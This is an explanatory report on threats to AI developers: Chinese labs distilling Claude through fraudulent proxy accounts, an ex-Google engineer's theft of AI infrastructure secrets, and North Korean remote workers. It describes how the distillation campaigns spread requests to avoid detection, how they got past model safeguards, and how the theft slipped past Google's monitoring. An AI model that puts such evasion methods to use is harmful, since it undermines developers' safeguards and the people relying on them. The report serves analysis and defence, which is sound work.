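The largest campaign Anthropic has measured was Alibaba's. The company reached Claude through proxy networks, which Chinese users call "transfer stations". These businesses open thousands of accounts with false identities and stolen payment cards, and use API keys stolen from legitimate customers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) describes one network that ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the labs' requests with those of unrelated customers.

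Alibaba had two main pools of accounts. The first contained nearly 5,000 accounts, which used disposable email addresses, virtual payment cards and connections that appeared to come from private homes. When Anthropic banned this pool, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to the second. Some of the accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so rival labs were using the same suppliers.

The requests concentrated on programming and on long, multi-step tasks for AI agents. Alibaba also got Claude to write out its reasoning, which Anthropic tries not to show customers in full. Sunny Cheung of the Jamestown Foundation, a research institute in Washington, told Reuters that teaching a model the reasoning behind an answer is much harder than teaching it the answer, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026). A transcript of good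 reasoning is therefore more valuable than the answer alone.

Alibaba then converted the saved transcripts into training examples. Anthropic says Alibaba used them to train three generations of Qwen models, 3.5 to 3.7, but doesn't explain how it knows what happened to the answers after they left its servers. It may know because the labs used Claude for this work too. SenseTime, another of the seven, had Claude write its distillation software and monitor its training runs, and Alibaba used Claude for research on the design of its models.

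### The seven companies

In February Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges, each consisting of a request and Claude's answer, from about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The September figures are much larger:

| Company | February 2026 report | September 2026 report | Period of the September figure | Average per day in that period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not named | Over 151 million | May to July | About 1.6 million |
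| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million | May to July | About 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | About 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Not named | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | About 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | Not named | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | About 20,000 |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No figure | | |
| SenseTime | Not named | No figure | | |

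The September figures add up to about 190 million, but they cover such different periods that the totals are a poor guide to who copied most intensively. DeepSeek's total is about half of Moonshot's, yet DeepSeek sent more than three times as many requests a day. Anthropic doesn't say why it chose these periods. Its count for Alibaba also grew quickly. In June it had accused operators linked to the company of extracting 28 million responses (Ofonagoro, 2026, *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*).

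There is no September figure for MiniMax or SenseTime, but their cases show two other ways to get transcripts. MiniMax set up a proxy service through a shell company with no obvious connection to it. The service sells access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models but no Chinese ones, not even MiniMax's own, and Anthropic infers that it exists to collect customers' exchanges. SenseTime bought transcripts from vendors, who had got them from apps and services that people used to reach Claude. A lab that buys all its transcripts needs no accounts of its own, so Anthropic could ban only the sellers.

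Zhipu's campaign is the most relevant to espionage because the company wanted hacking skills. Before it released its GLM-5.3 model, its researchers set hacking puzzles based on public lists of software flaws. They first tried to collect solutions from Anthropic's Fable, but gave up when its safeguards got in the way and used another American developer's top model instead. Zhipu published the weights of an earlier model, GLM-5.2, so any intelligence service could run it unobserved. In Anthropic's experiments, a model trained on copied exchanges could gain dangerous abilities in hacking or biology even when the exchanges contained little about either subject, and it didn't inherit the original model's safeguards.

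Anthropic attributes the campaigns to these companies with high confidence. In February it cited matching network addresses, shared infrastructure and metadata (the technical details attached to each request). It traced the metadata to specific researchers at DeepSeek and matched it to the public profiles of senior staff at Moonshot. Some of the accusations have support from OpenAI, which told a House committee in February that it had seen signs of DeepSeek trying to distil its models, according to Defense One (2026). VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) reports that OpenAI later linked people associated with Moonshot to an attempt to extract its models' hidden reasoning. Anthropic and OpenAI both compete with the companies they accuse, and outsiders can't examine the metadata.

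### Requests per account

On its busiest day, Alibaba's campaign sent nearly 3 million requests from more than 3,500 accounts. That is about 860 per account, or one every 100 seconds, day and night. Only a program could keep this up, but some legitimate business customers probably send far more, so the rate alone proves little. Thousands of new accounts doing this at once and asking about the same few subjects is more suspicious. Anthropic explained in February that a harmless-looking request stands out when variations of it arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

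Moonshot sent almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period through 5,380 accounts. That is about six a day from each, which an office worker could easily send. The requests would also have looked ordinary to anyone who read them, because Moonshot's customers had written most of them for their own purposes, with no shared template or subject. A limit on requests per account wouldn't have caught them, and neither would a search for repetitive wording.

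Most of these accounts appeared to be in Singapore or Japan. The same network supplied them, so Anthropic now tries to trace whole networks to an organisation instead of banning accounts one by one.

Spreading requests thinly across accounts limits how much a lab can copy. At Moonshot's rate per account, Alibaba would have needed about half a million accounts on its busiest day. Moonshot didn't collect most of its material this way. Its relayed requests came to about 30,000 a day, while its total for May to July averages 250,000 exchanges a day. Anthropic doesn't say how many accounts sent the rest. Xiaomi's much smaller campaign averaged about 13 requests a day per account, which would also have been hard to notice.

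### Customers who reached Claude without knowing it

When customers sent requests to Moonshot's Kimi model, the company silently forwarded some of them to Claude, mostly to Anthropic's Opus models, and presented Claude's answers as Kimi's. It saved at least some of these exchanges for training. Anthropic doesn't discuss Moonshot's motives, but the arrangement gave customers answers from a stronger model and gave Moonshot training examples based on real users' questions.

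DeepSeek did the same to selected customers who used its models inside programming tools such as Claude Code. Xiaomi's customers did get answers from Xiaomi's own MiMo models, but the company later ran their saved conversations through Claude to improve its training data.

Some of the customers worked for governments or handled government data:

- A user whom Anthropic judged likely to be affiliated with the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's military, asked Kimi whether a person under surveillance was behaving abnormally. The user had loaded footage from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu, including some outside PLA facilities.
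- Engineers building a case management system for a Chinese city's police used DeepSeek to make a tool that compares people's movements with police records.
- An IT operator working with data from an agency associated with Russia's Ministry of Defence exposed working credentials for a government database through DeepSeek.
- An engineer at a major Chinese state-owned company revealed internal code, and live credentials belonging to several large firms, through Kimi.

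All of this went to an American company's servers. The users may have thought a Chinese model was the safer choice, and they had no way to know where their requests were going. Anthropic says it shares intelligence with authorities where appropriate, but does not say whether it handed over any of this material.

The conversations also exposed private customers' data, including names, email addresses and company information from hundreds of people writing in at least a dozen languages. Many of these people had reached the Chinese models through routing services, which pass requests to a choice of models and are popular in the United States and Europe. In Xiaomi's case, Anthropic found no indication that Americans' data was exposed.

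Only Anthropic has described the relays. A customer who saved Kimi's answers might be able to find signs of Claude in them, but nobody appears to have published such a check.

### Did the Chinese government direct the campaigns?

On 23 April 2026 Michael Kratsios, President Trump's chief science adviser, sent federal agencies a memo about distillation. He accused foreign entities "principally based in China" of deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns against American models, PBS (2026) reported. He named no companies, and his phrase described only where the entities were based. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) called them "China-backed actors", a stronger claim. Google's threat intelligence group had found that attempts to extract its own models' abilities came from private firms and researchers.

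The two accounts are compatible, because a private firm in China can copy a model without an order from the state. In September the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency went further than Kratsios had. *Alibaba, DeepSeek have 'systematically' siphoned AI models, says US* (Shepard, 2026) reports that the agencies accused six companies by name and judged that the copying likely took place "with knowledge of the Chinese government". Five of the six were also on Anthropic's list. The agencies added StepFun and left out Xiaomi and SenseTime. They may have used evidence from Anthropic, so the overlap may not be independent confirmation.

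The documents that Reuters reviewed show that Beijing encourages distillation in general but doesn't instruct companies to copy American models. In January 2026, for example, eight government agencies published a plan for AI in manufacturing that supports distillation for industrial use. One person familiar with the discussions told Reuters that Chinese developers have also recently asked the industry ministry how to distinguish ordinary use of foreign models from organised collection of their output. The developers would have had less need to ask if they were acting on government orders.

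The relays are further evidence against state direction. A government running these campaigns would be unlikely to have let its army's surveillance footage and its police force's software projects pass to an American company. Its agencies might have failed to coordinate, but the simpler explanation is that Moonshot and DeepSeek were pursuing their own commercial interests and paid little attention to whose data they were forwarding.

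Alibaba's alleged military links could be evidence of a closer connection to the state, but even a firm with military customers could have copied Claude for purely commercial reasons. The Pentagon put the company on a list of firms that allegedly support the Chinese military. Alibaba challenged the listing in June, and in late October a US federal judge ruled in its favour and blocked some of the restrictions, according to Global Times' *Alibaba rejects US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary*.

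Chinese military researchers have also distilled American models themselves. In a 2025 paper, members of PLA Unit 96941, an intelligence and cyber-warfare unit in Beijing, described using OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to summarise software code. They then trained a Chinese model on the summaries, for use entirely inside military networks. Researchers at the North University of China, which has close ties to the weapons industry, used Claude to generate training examples for a program that monitors social media. AsiaOne reports that these cases come from a Reuters review of more than 80 papers and patents, many of which the Jamestown Foundation had collected.

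The PLA unit's project was clearly state work, though nothing in the report connects it to networks of fraudulent accounts. The companies' campaigns were state-aligned at most. They served Beijing's wish for strong domestic models, but the companies had ample reason of their own to want such models.

In July Kratsios made a more specific accusation, writing on X that the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Fable to develop Kimi K3 (SiliconANGLE, *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI*, 2026). Anthropic's September report doesn't confirm this, and the only lab it describes trying to copy Fable is Zhipu. Kratsios may have had other information, but he published none with the post.

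Moonshot denied the accusation and credited K3's improvements to its own innovations, including changes to the model's architecture. The denial predates Anthropic's description of the relays and doesn't address them. None of the six companies in the September advisory, including Moonshot, immediately responded to Bloomberg's requests for comment.

Beijing's replies have been angrier. China's embassy in Washington called the April accusations "pure slander", according to PC Gamer. In *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026), issued in July, a spokesperson for China's Ministry of Commerce said the claims lacked any actual evidence and that many American companies had distilled Chinese models. The spokesperson also cast doubt on the accusations by citing the extremely short interval between American and Chinese releases. That argument is weak, because a lab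 can start copying a new model on the day it comes out. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

### Theft or a breach of terms

Distillation is not in itself illegal, as NDTV notes. On one view, a company that breaks Anthropic's rules on how customers may use Claude's answers has broken a contract, and calling this espionage or theft is an exaggeration. Even the US agencies' complaints included violations of terms of use.

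Many critics also thought Anthropic was in no position to complain. Tory Green, co-founder of the AI infrastructure firm IO.Net, wrote that the company had trained on the open internet and now spoke of "distillation attacks" when others learned from Anthropic. Elon Musk accused the company of stealing training data "at a massive scale", according to Financial Express' *‘Anthropic has to pay Billions for Theft’*. Musk's AI company makes Grok, which the US agencies later listed among the models that Chinese firms had copied. Fudan University, in Shanghai, published a critique arguing that Washington was using a technical dispute as a reason for new technology controls.

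Anthropic supports restricting chip sales to China, and it argued in its February report that distillation strengthened the case for the restrictions. The US government also treats the issue as a matter of national security. In a June 2026 memorandum, the president told military and intelligence agencies to protect advanced models from foreign theft, according to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster, protect models from China*.

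The charge of hypocrisy is a fair answer to the complaint that Chinese labs learn from other people's work, but not to the complaint about fraud. Proxy networks that pay with stolen cards or use a stranger's API key are stealing from people who have no part in the dispute. Someone could believe that anyone should be free to train on Claude's answers and still object to how these labs obtained them.

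The American and Chinese governments are closer in principle than their public statements suggest. WHDH's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft* reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions for distillation attacks that "cross the line into IP theft", which implies that some distillation doesn't. At meetings in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique but told American officials that they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft. They made no concrete commitments.

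### How much copying helps

The US agencies called distillation "the critical core" of the companies' model development. One American official told Reuters that the US government considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers' work disagreed and said it was one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

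Distillation probably matters more in the later stage of model development than in the first. Developers first use enormous amounts of data and computing power to give a model general abilities. They then refine it for particular tasks, a stage called post-training. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that measures against distillation mostly affect post-training, and so the smaller updates between major releases. Restrictions on computing power have a larger effect on the first stage, which flagship models depend on.

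Zhipu's experience suggests that safeguards against distillation can delay flagship models too. The company missed its planned November 2026 release of GLM-5.5, though it released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, that month. One person familiar with the matter told Reuters that increasingly effective safeguards were part of the reason for the delay, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). If so, Zhipu had been relying on copied answers for its most important model, but the claim rests on this single anonymous source. New American chip restrictions may delay GLM-5.5 further.

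A copy can also be weaker than it looks. Kratsios' April memo described copied models as seeming comparable on selected tests at a fraction of the cost, according to ASIS International. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reported that British and American government testers found in July that the hacking abilities of Moonshot's Kimi K3 were significantly below those of other leading models. Whether or not Moonshot copied Fable, its model was behind the best American ones in the skill that would matter most to a spy. The Shanghai researchers who used o1's answers also warned that, in the long term, too much distillation could leave developers dependent on other companies' breakthroughs.

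A lab that loses most of its fraudulent accounts could still get enough material to improve its model. In Anthropic's own experiments, distillation brought significant gains in programming, reasoning and agent tasks with fewer exchanges than the Chinese labs had collected.

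## The Google engineer convicted of economic espionage

A lab that copies Claude's answers learns little about the computing systems on which Anthropic trains Claude, but an employee with the right access can copy documents that explain such systems. Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied more than a thousand documents, and in January 2026 a jury in San Francisco found him guilty of theft of trade secrets and of economic espionage. On 20 August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions for lack of evidence that Ding had intended to benefit the Chinese government or known that he would, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The theft convictions stand, and both sides are appealing.

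### What Ding copied

Ding moved to the United States in 2010, earned a master's degree and worked for two chip companies before joining Google in 2019. The Wire China, a magazine about Chinese business, gives the fullest account of what followed. He worked on the data centres where Google trains its largest models, and could read internal documents about Nvidia's chips and Google's own AI chips, Tensor Processing Units (TPUs).

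The engineer pasted text and screenshots from the company's intranet into the Notes app on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal Google account. A member of Google's security team testified that the pasting removed details, such as the author and original folder, that Google's monitoring software used to spot confidential material. Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case* puts the total at 1,255 documents, or about 14,000 pages, between the spring of 2022 and the spring of 2023. Prosecutors claimed that 105 of the documents contained trade secrets.

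According to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, the secrets covered the design of Google's chips, the software that lets them communicate, and the software that combines thousands of them into one supercomputer. They also covered a network card that Google designed to move data quickly between machines.

The stolen information included no model weights, but it could be more useful than weights to a state that wants to train its own models. Stolen weights provide one finished model, which newer models soon overtake, while knowing how to run the hardware helps with every later model. The largest models don't fit on one chip, so engineers split the work among thousands of chips, a technique called clustering that can cut training from years to weeks. A country with plenty of chips could still struggle to make them work together.

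Steve Novak, an expert witness for the defence, thought it "very implausible" that anyone could use the 105 documents to replicate Google's system or any part of it. A recruiter told Ding that technical staff at one Chinese company worried that people like him, used to Google's mostly home-made systems, might not adapt elsewhere. But even without a complete blueprint, a competitor could save months of failed experiments by knowing which designs Google had settled on.

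### Two Chinese start-ups

Ding's first talks with Rongshu, a Beijing data-security start-up, were in May 2022, when he spoke to its chairman, Yuan Ye, by video. He began copying files the same month, with an upload of 129 on 21 May. In June Yuan offered him the post of chief technology officer at 100,000 yuan (about $14,000) a month. Two months later Yuan asked him to tell the staff about Google's internal library. Ding said it would be better to discuss it when he was back, and that the documents were confidential but knowledge wasn't, once someone had left the job.

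The two men drew up a plan for a supercomputer built from Nvidia chips. Several large investors turned them down, one because the pitch lacked technical detail. Ding left Rongshu in late April 2023.

He then applied to MiraclePlus, a Chinese programme for start-ups founded by Lu Qi, a former Microsoft executive. Prosecutors said he sent it a video passing off Google's technology as his own product. He also listed a Google vice president as a referee, although the two had never met, and gave an email address for the vice president that prosecutors said Ding had set up himself. When MiraclePlus wrote to that address to arrange a call, someone agreed, and the next day Ding downloaded a voice-changing program.

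MiraclePlus accepted him. In October he founded Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, and in November he pitched it to an audience in Beijing. In his slides, he described himself as one of fewer than ten people in the world able to build a computing platform with tens of thousands of chips, and proposed to "replicate and upgrade" Google's.

### How Google found out

Google's security staff caught a small part of the copying in early December 2023 and then closed the case. They had found 66 files transferred from Ding's work computer to his personal account. Some contained information about employees, so the staff suspected that he was leaving and might poach colleagues. An investigator questioned him by video on 8 December. Ding denied having another job and signed a statement that he had deleted any confidential files.

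He was in China raising money at the time, and it was one in the morning there. He had left his badge with his intern, who swiped it at the California office to make it look like he was at work. His laptop's network address showed that he was abroad, but nobody at Google compared the two records.

Ding resigned on 26 December. Two days later someone outside the company, whose identity isn't public, told Google about the Beijing presentation. Investigators suspended his access and found the uploads in the laptop's logs. By then he had deleted thousands of PDFs from the laptop. Google went to the FBI on 5 January 2024, and agents broke down his door the next morning, a day before his one-way flight to Beijing.

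Google's witnesses said that the software tracking uploads and downloads records six million events a day. That volume partly excuses Google for missing the uploads, but not for missing the badge discrepancy, since badge scans in California are easy to compare with a laptop's location in China. Nicholas Eftimiades, a former US defence official who tracks Chinese economic espionage, called Google's work on insider threats "horrific". He also noted how openly Ding had advertised what he took. A trained agent would have kept quiet, and Google might never have received its tip.

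### What prosecutors have to prove

The first indictment, in March 2024, charged four counts of trade secret theft. In February 2025 prosecutors replaced it with one that sorted the documents into seven categories and charged both theft and economic espionage for each, according to the Justice Department's *Superseding Indictment Charges Chinese National*.

Both offences require a trade secret, information that is valuable because others don't have it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. The offences differ mainly in whom the thief means to help.

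| | Theft of trade secrets | Economic espionage |
|---|---|---|
| Section of title 18, US Code | 1832 | 1831 |
| Whom the thief must intend to benefit | Anyone other than the owner | A foreign government, its agent, or a body that it controls or sponsors (knowing that the theft will benefit them is enough) |
| Harm to the owner | The thief must intend it or know that it will follow | Not required |
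| Maximum penalty per count | 10 years and $250,000 | 15 years and $5 million |

The law on economic espionage doesn't require the thief to work for a foreign government. Ding asked Judge Chhabria to dismiss the espionage charges because no government had sponsored or coordinated the theft. Courthouse News reported that the judge refused because the text of the law contains no such requirement. An appeals court had reached the same conclusion in another engineer's case, summarised in Midpage's *United States v. Zheng*. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* therefore overstates what prosecutors had to prove when it attributes Ding's partial acquittal to a failure to show that he was working for China. They only had to prove that he intended to benefit its government, or knew that he would. Law360's *USA v. Ding* (2024), a running file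 on the case, records that the judge doubted even this in June 2025, seven months before the trial.

### The evidence about the Chinese government

Prosecutors had three main kinds of evidence that Ding meant to help the Chinese state:

- In late 2023 he applied to a "talent plan" in Shanghai, a government scheme that recruits experts from abroad. He wrote that he wanted to help China reach an international level of computing infrastructure.
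- His presentations to investors cited Beijing's policies promoting AI.
- He intended to help two government-controlled bodies develop an AI supercomputer and custom chips.

The Justice Department's statement on the verdict doesn't name the two bodies. The Wire China mentions several state-linked contacts, including Lingang Group, a state-owned company in Shanghai. Ding told Lu that Lingang would put 10 million yuan into Zhisuan if Lu took part. Ding's list of prospective customers included the state-owned supercomputer maker Sugon and a research institute under China's industry ministry.

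The defence replied that Ding had done nothing with the files. Prosecutors offered no evidence that he had sent them to anyone, or even opened them after uploading them. His lawyers denied that the files were trade secrets and described them as personal notes that helped him remember his work. He had taken notes on everything since his first day, including a self-help book. In his closing speech, defence lawyer Grant Fondo told the jury that Ding "apparently intended to do stuff that he never actually did", as Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026) reported.

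The jury convicted Ding on all 14 counts after deliberating for about three hours. The defence was weak on the theft charges because the law punishes taking secrets with the intent to profit, whether or not the thief profits. Judge Chhabria upheld the theft convictions in June. He found "overwhelming evidence" that Ding had meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026).

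The espionage counts failed because of the dates:

| Period | What Ding did with the files | His dealings in China |
|---|---|---|
| May 2022 to April 2023 | Copied and uploaded them | Rongshu, a private start-up, and private investors |
| May to August 2023 | Uploaded the video for MiraclePlus | Applied to MiraclePlus |
| September to November 2023 | No known copying of the trade secrets | Founded Zhisuan and met state-linked partners |
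| December 2023 | Downloaded the stolen files to his own computer | Applied to the Shanghai talent plan |

Nearly all the evidence about the Chinese government dates from the autumn of 2023, at least four months after the copying that prosecutors had presented as the theft. At a hearing in June, Chhabria told them it was a "real stretch" to infer what Ding intended in April from what he did in September or October. Prosecutor Casey Boome answered that a reasonable jury could find that Ding had planned to work with Chinese state bodies as early as May 2022, but at that time Ding was talking to a private company about a job.

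Prosecutors also argued that the December download belonged to the same continuing crime. This was their better argument, because by then Ding had contacts with the state. Chhabria rejected it because prosecutors hadn't told the jury that the download was itself a theft. Fondo said they could have fixed the problem at trial with a few sentences.

Better drafting might not have saved the espionage counts, however, because the judge also doubted what the later evidence showed. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes his finding that, by the end of 2023, Ding had merely developed an intent "to make money off the Chinese government". None of his colleagues in China appeared to have links to the government, and nothing showed that he meant to hand secrets to an official. The distinction between helping a government and making money from it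 is open to argument, because a state body that buys a working supercomputer benefits from it even if the seller cares only about the price.

On this evidence, Ding stole to get rich and saw the Chinese state as a good customer. His venture could count as state-aligned from the autumn of 2023, but nobody has shown that any official asked him to take anything.

### Sentence, appeals and sanctions

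On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. He also ordered Ding to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution, according to Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*. Miller reports a fine of $2,500, while Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports $25,000. Prosecutors had asked for 70 months, and the probation office had recommended at most six months, according to the Vietnamese outlet Soha's *Ăn trộm 14.000 trang tài liệu mật AI mang về Trung Quốc*.

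Ding's lawyers asked for three months of home confinement, arguing that Google had suffered no actual loss, as MLex's *Ex-Google engineer seeks home confinement in trade secrets case* (2026) reported, and that Ding had lost his career and might be deported. The judge found that too lenient for what he called a "systematic, brazen effort to steal Google's property". Less than two weeks earlier, he had described the scheme as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. Both descriptions are fair if the first refers to the year-long copying and the second to Ding's plans for using what he copied.

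The Justice Department is appealing Judge Chhabria's decision to overturn the espionage convictions, according to Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). Ding is appealing his theft convictions, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. The appeals judges needn't defer to Chhabria on whether a rational jury could have convicted Ding of espionage. If they disagree with him, they can restore the jury's verdict without a new trial.

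On 19 October, without waiting for the appeals, the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, MiraclePlus and three companies linked to MiraclePlus. It used a 2023 law that targets firms that knowingly take part in, or benefit from, significant theft of American trade secrets. The department didn't need to show that a foreign government was involved, a point the US government had just lost in court.

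MiraclePlus denied having invested in Zhisuan and said the sanctions came without warning, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*. The Wire China reports that Ding signed an agreement in November 2023 giving MiraclePlus a 7 per cent stake. Both accounts could be true if MiraclePlus never paid for the stake. China's commerce ministry called the sanctions "egregious", threatened unspecified countermeasures and said the country's progress in AI had nothing to do with stolen trade secrets.

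### Other trade secret cases

The FBI called Ding's conviction the first for economic espionage involving AI, so the closest comparisons come from other industries. In November 2025 a jury in New York State convicted Ji Wang, a fibre laser specialist, of economic espionage (the Justice Department's *Fiber laser expert convicted by a federal jury of economic espionage*). Like Ding, Zheng, the engineer whose appeal helped settle what the law requires, had sought money and partnerships from Chinese government bodies. A jury convicted him of conspiracy to commit economic espionage but not of several other charges, and he was sentenced to 24 months.

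Prosecutors have often settled for the lesser offence of theft of trade secrets. Peter Kisang Kim took secrets from the chip maker Broadcom and used them at a Chinese start-up, which is more than anyone proved against Ding, and was sentenced to eight months in prison for that offence (Justice Department, *Former Broadcom Engineer Sentenced To Eight Months In Prison*). Peter Williams, a former executive at the defence contractor L3Harris, pleaded guilty to it in 2025. In February 2026 the US Treasury sanctioned four people and three organisations, some of them in Russia and the United Arab Emirates, for acquiring and distributing harmful cyber tools (Arab News, *US imposes cyber-related sanctions on Russian, UAE individuals and entities*, 2026).

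## North Korean remote workers and the screening of staff

North Korea's government runs a scheme in which IT workers get remote jobs at foreign companies under other people's names and give the government most of their pay. A company that hires over video calls can employ one without knowing it. At an AI developer, such an employee could copy files worth far more than their salary.

### How the scheme works

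A placement usually goes like this:

1. The worker takes on an identity. Most of the names and addresses that employers receive belong to real people, the FBI says in Help Net Security's *FBI raids 40+ laptop farms helping North Korea pocket US tech salaries* (2026).
2. The worker applies for jobs in bulk. The security company Recorded Future followed one group that used at least 22 invented people and sent up to 60 applications a day, according to ITPro's *‘The scale of PurpleDelta’s operation is easy to miss’*.
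3. Someone gets through the interview. Some workers paste the questions into ChatGPT and read out the answers, while others pay Americans to appear on camera for them.
4. The employer posts a laptop to what it believes is the new employee's home. The address is a "laptop farm", where a paid helper keeps the machine running so that the worker can control it from abroad.
5. The worker does the job, often while holding others.
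6. The salary goes to a helper's bank account or a shell company, and from there towards North Korea.

The evidence of state control over North Korean remote workers is more extensive than in most cases of AI misuse, as it includes court records, seized equipment and a defector's account as well as companies' logs. In the FBI's *Alert to Countries, Companies, and Other Entities Regarding North Korean IT Workers* (2026), eleven governments warned in July 2026 that the workers send their salaries to "their parent North Korean agencies". The scheme is therefore state-directed, even though many of the people who keep it going are Americans.

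Kejia Wang of New Jersey managed one such network. He supervised at least five people who kept hundreds of company computers in their homes, and he set up shell companies to make the remote workers look legitimate. The U.S. Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme* reports more than 80 stolen identities and more than 100 deceived companies between 2021 and October 2024. Wang received a nine-year sentence. The six American helpers together earned nearly $700,000.

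The scheme's main purpose is to fund nuclear weapons and missiles. The United Nations estimates that it has brought in $250 million to $600 million a year since 2018, according to Fortune (2025), and the U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Facilitators of DPRK IT Worker Fraud Targeting U.S. Businesses* puts the 2024 total at nearly $800 million. A defector said each worker had to earn $10,000 a month. At that rate, earning $800 million in a year would take about 6,700 workers, which is consistent with Fortune's description of thousands.

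Individual prosecutions involve much smaller sums. Wang's network brought in a little over $5 million, or about $50,000 per company. Two men arrested in 2026 allegedly helped workers earn more than $3 million from about 70 companies (Greig, 2026, *Two arrested as DOJ takes down laptop farms*). These averages are well below a year's pay for most American software engineers, so many placements were probably short or part-time.

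The FBI's *North Korean IT Workers Conducting Data Extortion* (2025) warned that some workers were also copying employers' confidential data and demanding money. By October 2026 the bureau was reporting death threats against former managers and their families after companies fired the workers.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic saw

OpenAI described the scheme twice in 2025. In February, the company reported in *Deceptive Employment Scheme* (2025) that it had banned dozens of accounts. The users had ChatGPT write CVs for invented applicants and create fake referees. Once they had apparently been hired, they used it to write code and messages to colleagues. They also asked it for excuses for avoiding video calls, working odd hours or logging in from the wrong country.

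In June, OpenAI distinguished the core operators from people who were probably their contractors. The core operators tried to automate writing CVs and looked for Americans to host laptops. The contractors, some of them apparently in Africa, filled in applications and asked when they would be paid.

OpenAI couldn't determine the users' locations or nationalities, and said only that their behaviour was consistent with schemes that others had connected to North Korea. It also couldn't tell how many of the job applications had succeeded.

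Anthropic's August 2025 report attributed the accounts it found to North Korean operatives without such reservations. The investigation started from public reports and from leads that other organisations shared privately. About 80 per cent of the use looked like work for a current employer. By subject, 61 per cent was building the visible parts of websites and apps, 26 per cent was other programming, 10 per cent was interview preparation and 3 per cent was work on servers.

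Anthropic claimed that these users depended completely on AI and didn't seem able to write code, fix errors or write a professional message without Claude. In example conversations that Anthropic had rewritten, users asked how to use Outlook and what a colleague meant by a cheerful remark about a picnic. North Korea used to train its workers for years at elite universities, which limited how many it could send out. Anthropic concluded that AI had removed this limit.

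That conclusion goes further than the evidence. Anthropic's logs may overrepresent the weakest workers, because people who need the most help send the most requests. Skilled programmers also have chatbots write much of their code. Nearly a year later, the eleven governments still said the workers often had high-level technical skills. But Recorded Future found workers who read out ChatGPT's answers word for word and sometimes repeated its mistakes. AI has probably let North Korea add less capable workers to the skilled ones it already had.

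In its shorter summary, Anthropic also said it had found operatives using Claude to get and keep jobs at Fortune 500 technology companies. The full report attributes the Fortune 500 detail to public reporting. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI named any employer or included a reply from North Korea.

### Has an AI developer hired one?

Nobody has publicly identified an AI developer that hired a North Korean worker. The closest known case involves a defence contractor in California that makes AI-powered equipment. Between January and April 2024, someone overseas used one of the company's laptops, through Wang's network, to reach technical files, some of which were marked as subject to US arms export rules.

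Another suspected operative applied for a remote job as an AI architect at Nisos, a security company that investigates this scheme for its clients. According to Nisos' *Exposing a Fraudulent DPRK Candidate* (2026), the applicant used a stolen identity, a new email address and a CV written with AI, and claimed to live in Florida. Nisos caught the applicant through background research and targeted interview questions.

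The lack of a known case at an AI developer is weak evidence that there hasn't been one, because companies seldom disclose that they have hired an impostor and court papers often leave victims unnamed. Other employers have struggled to keep these workers out. Fortune reported, citing court records, that hundreds of Fortune 500 companies have hired them.

### Checking people before and after hiring

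North Korean remote workers can pass an ordinary background check by using a real person's identity. CyberScoop reported that the security firm KnowBe4 hired a software engineer in 2024 after checking the applicant's background and references and holding four video interviews. The name belonged to an American with nothing suspicious in their past, and the photograph was a stock image altered with AI. KnowBe4's security staff discovered the deception only when they noticed suspicious activity from the new hire.

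The eleven governments recommend inspecting identity documents closely and interviewing candidates in person. They also warn that North Korean workers increasingly use stand-ins, some of whom will meet an employer face to face. Recorded Future's Alexander Leslie advises companies to keep checking where workers and their laptops are after hiring them. Requiring regular office attendance would defeat most laptop farms, though attendance records can be faked, as Ding's were when his intern swiped his badge for him.

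Checks at hiring also do little about honest employees who change later. Aviv Nahum, chief executive of Above Security, which sells tools for detecting insiders, told the *Wall Street Journal*, in an article republished by Mint, that companies traditionally verify someone's identity and then trust what the person does. He has a commercial interest in this claim, but the Ding case supports his point. Google hired Ding, an engineer with a genuine work history, who began copying files three years later.

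### Limiting what one person can reach

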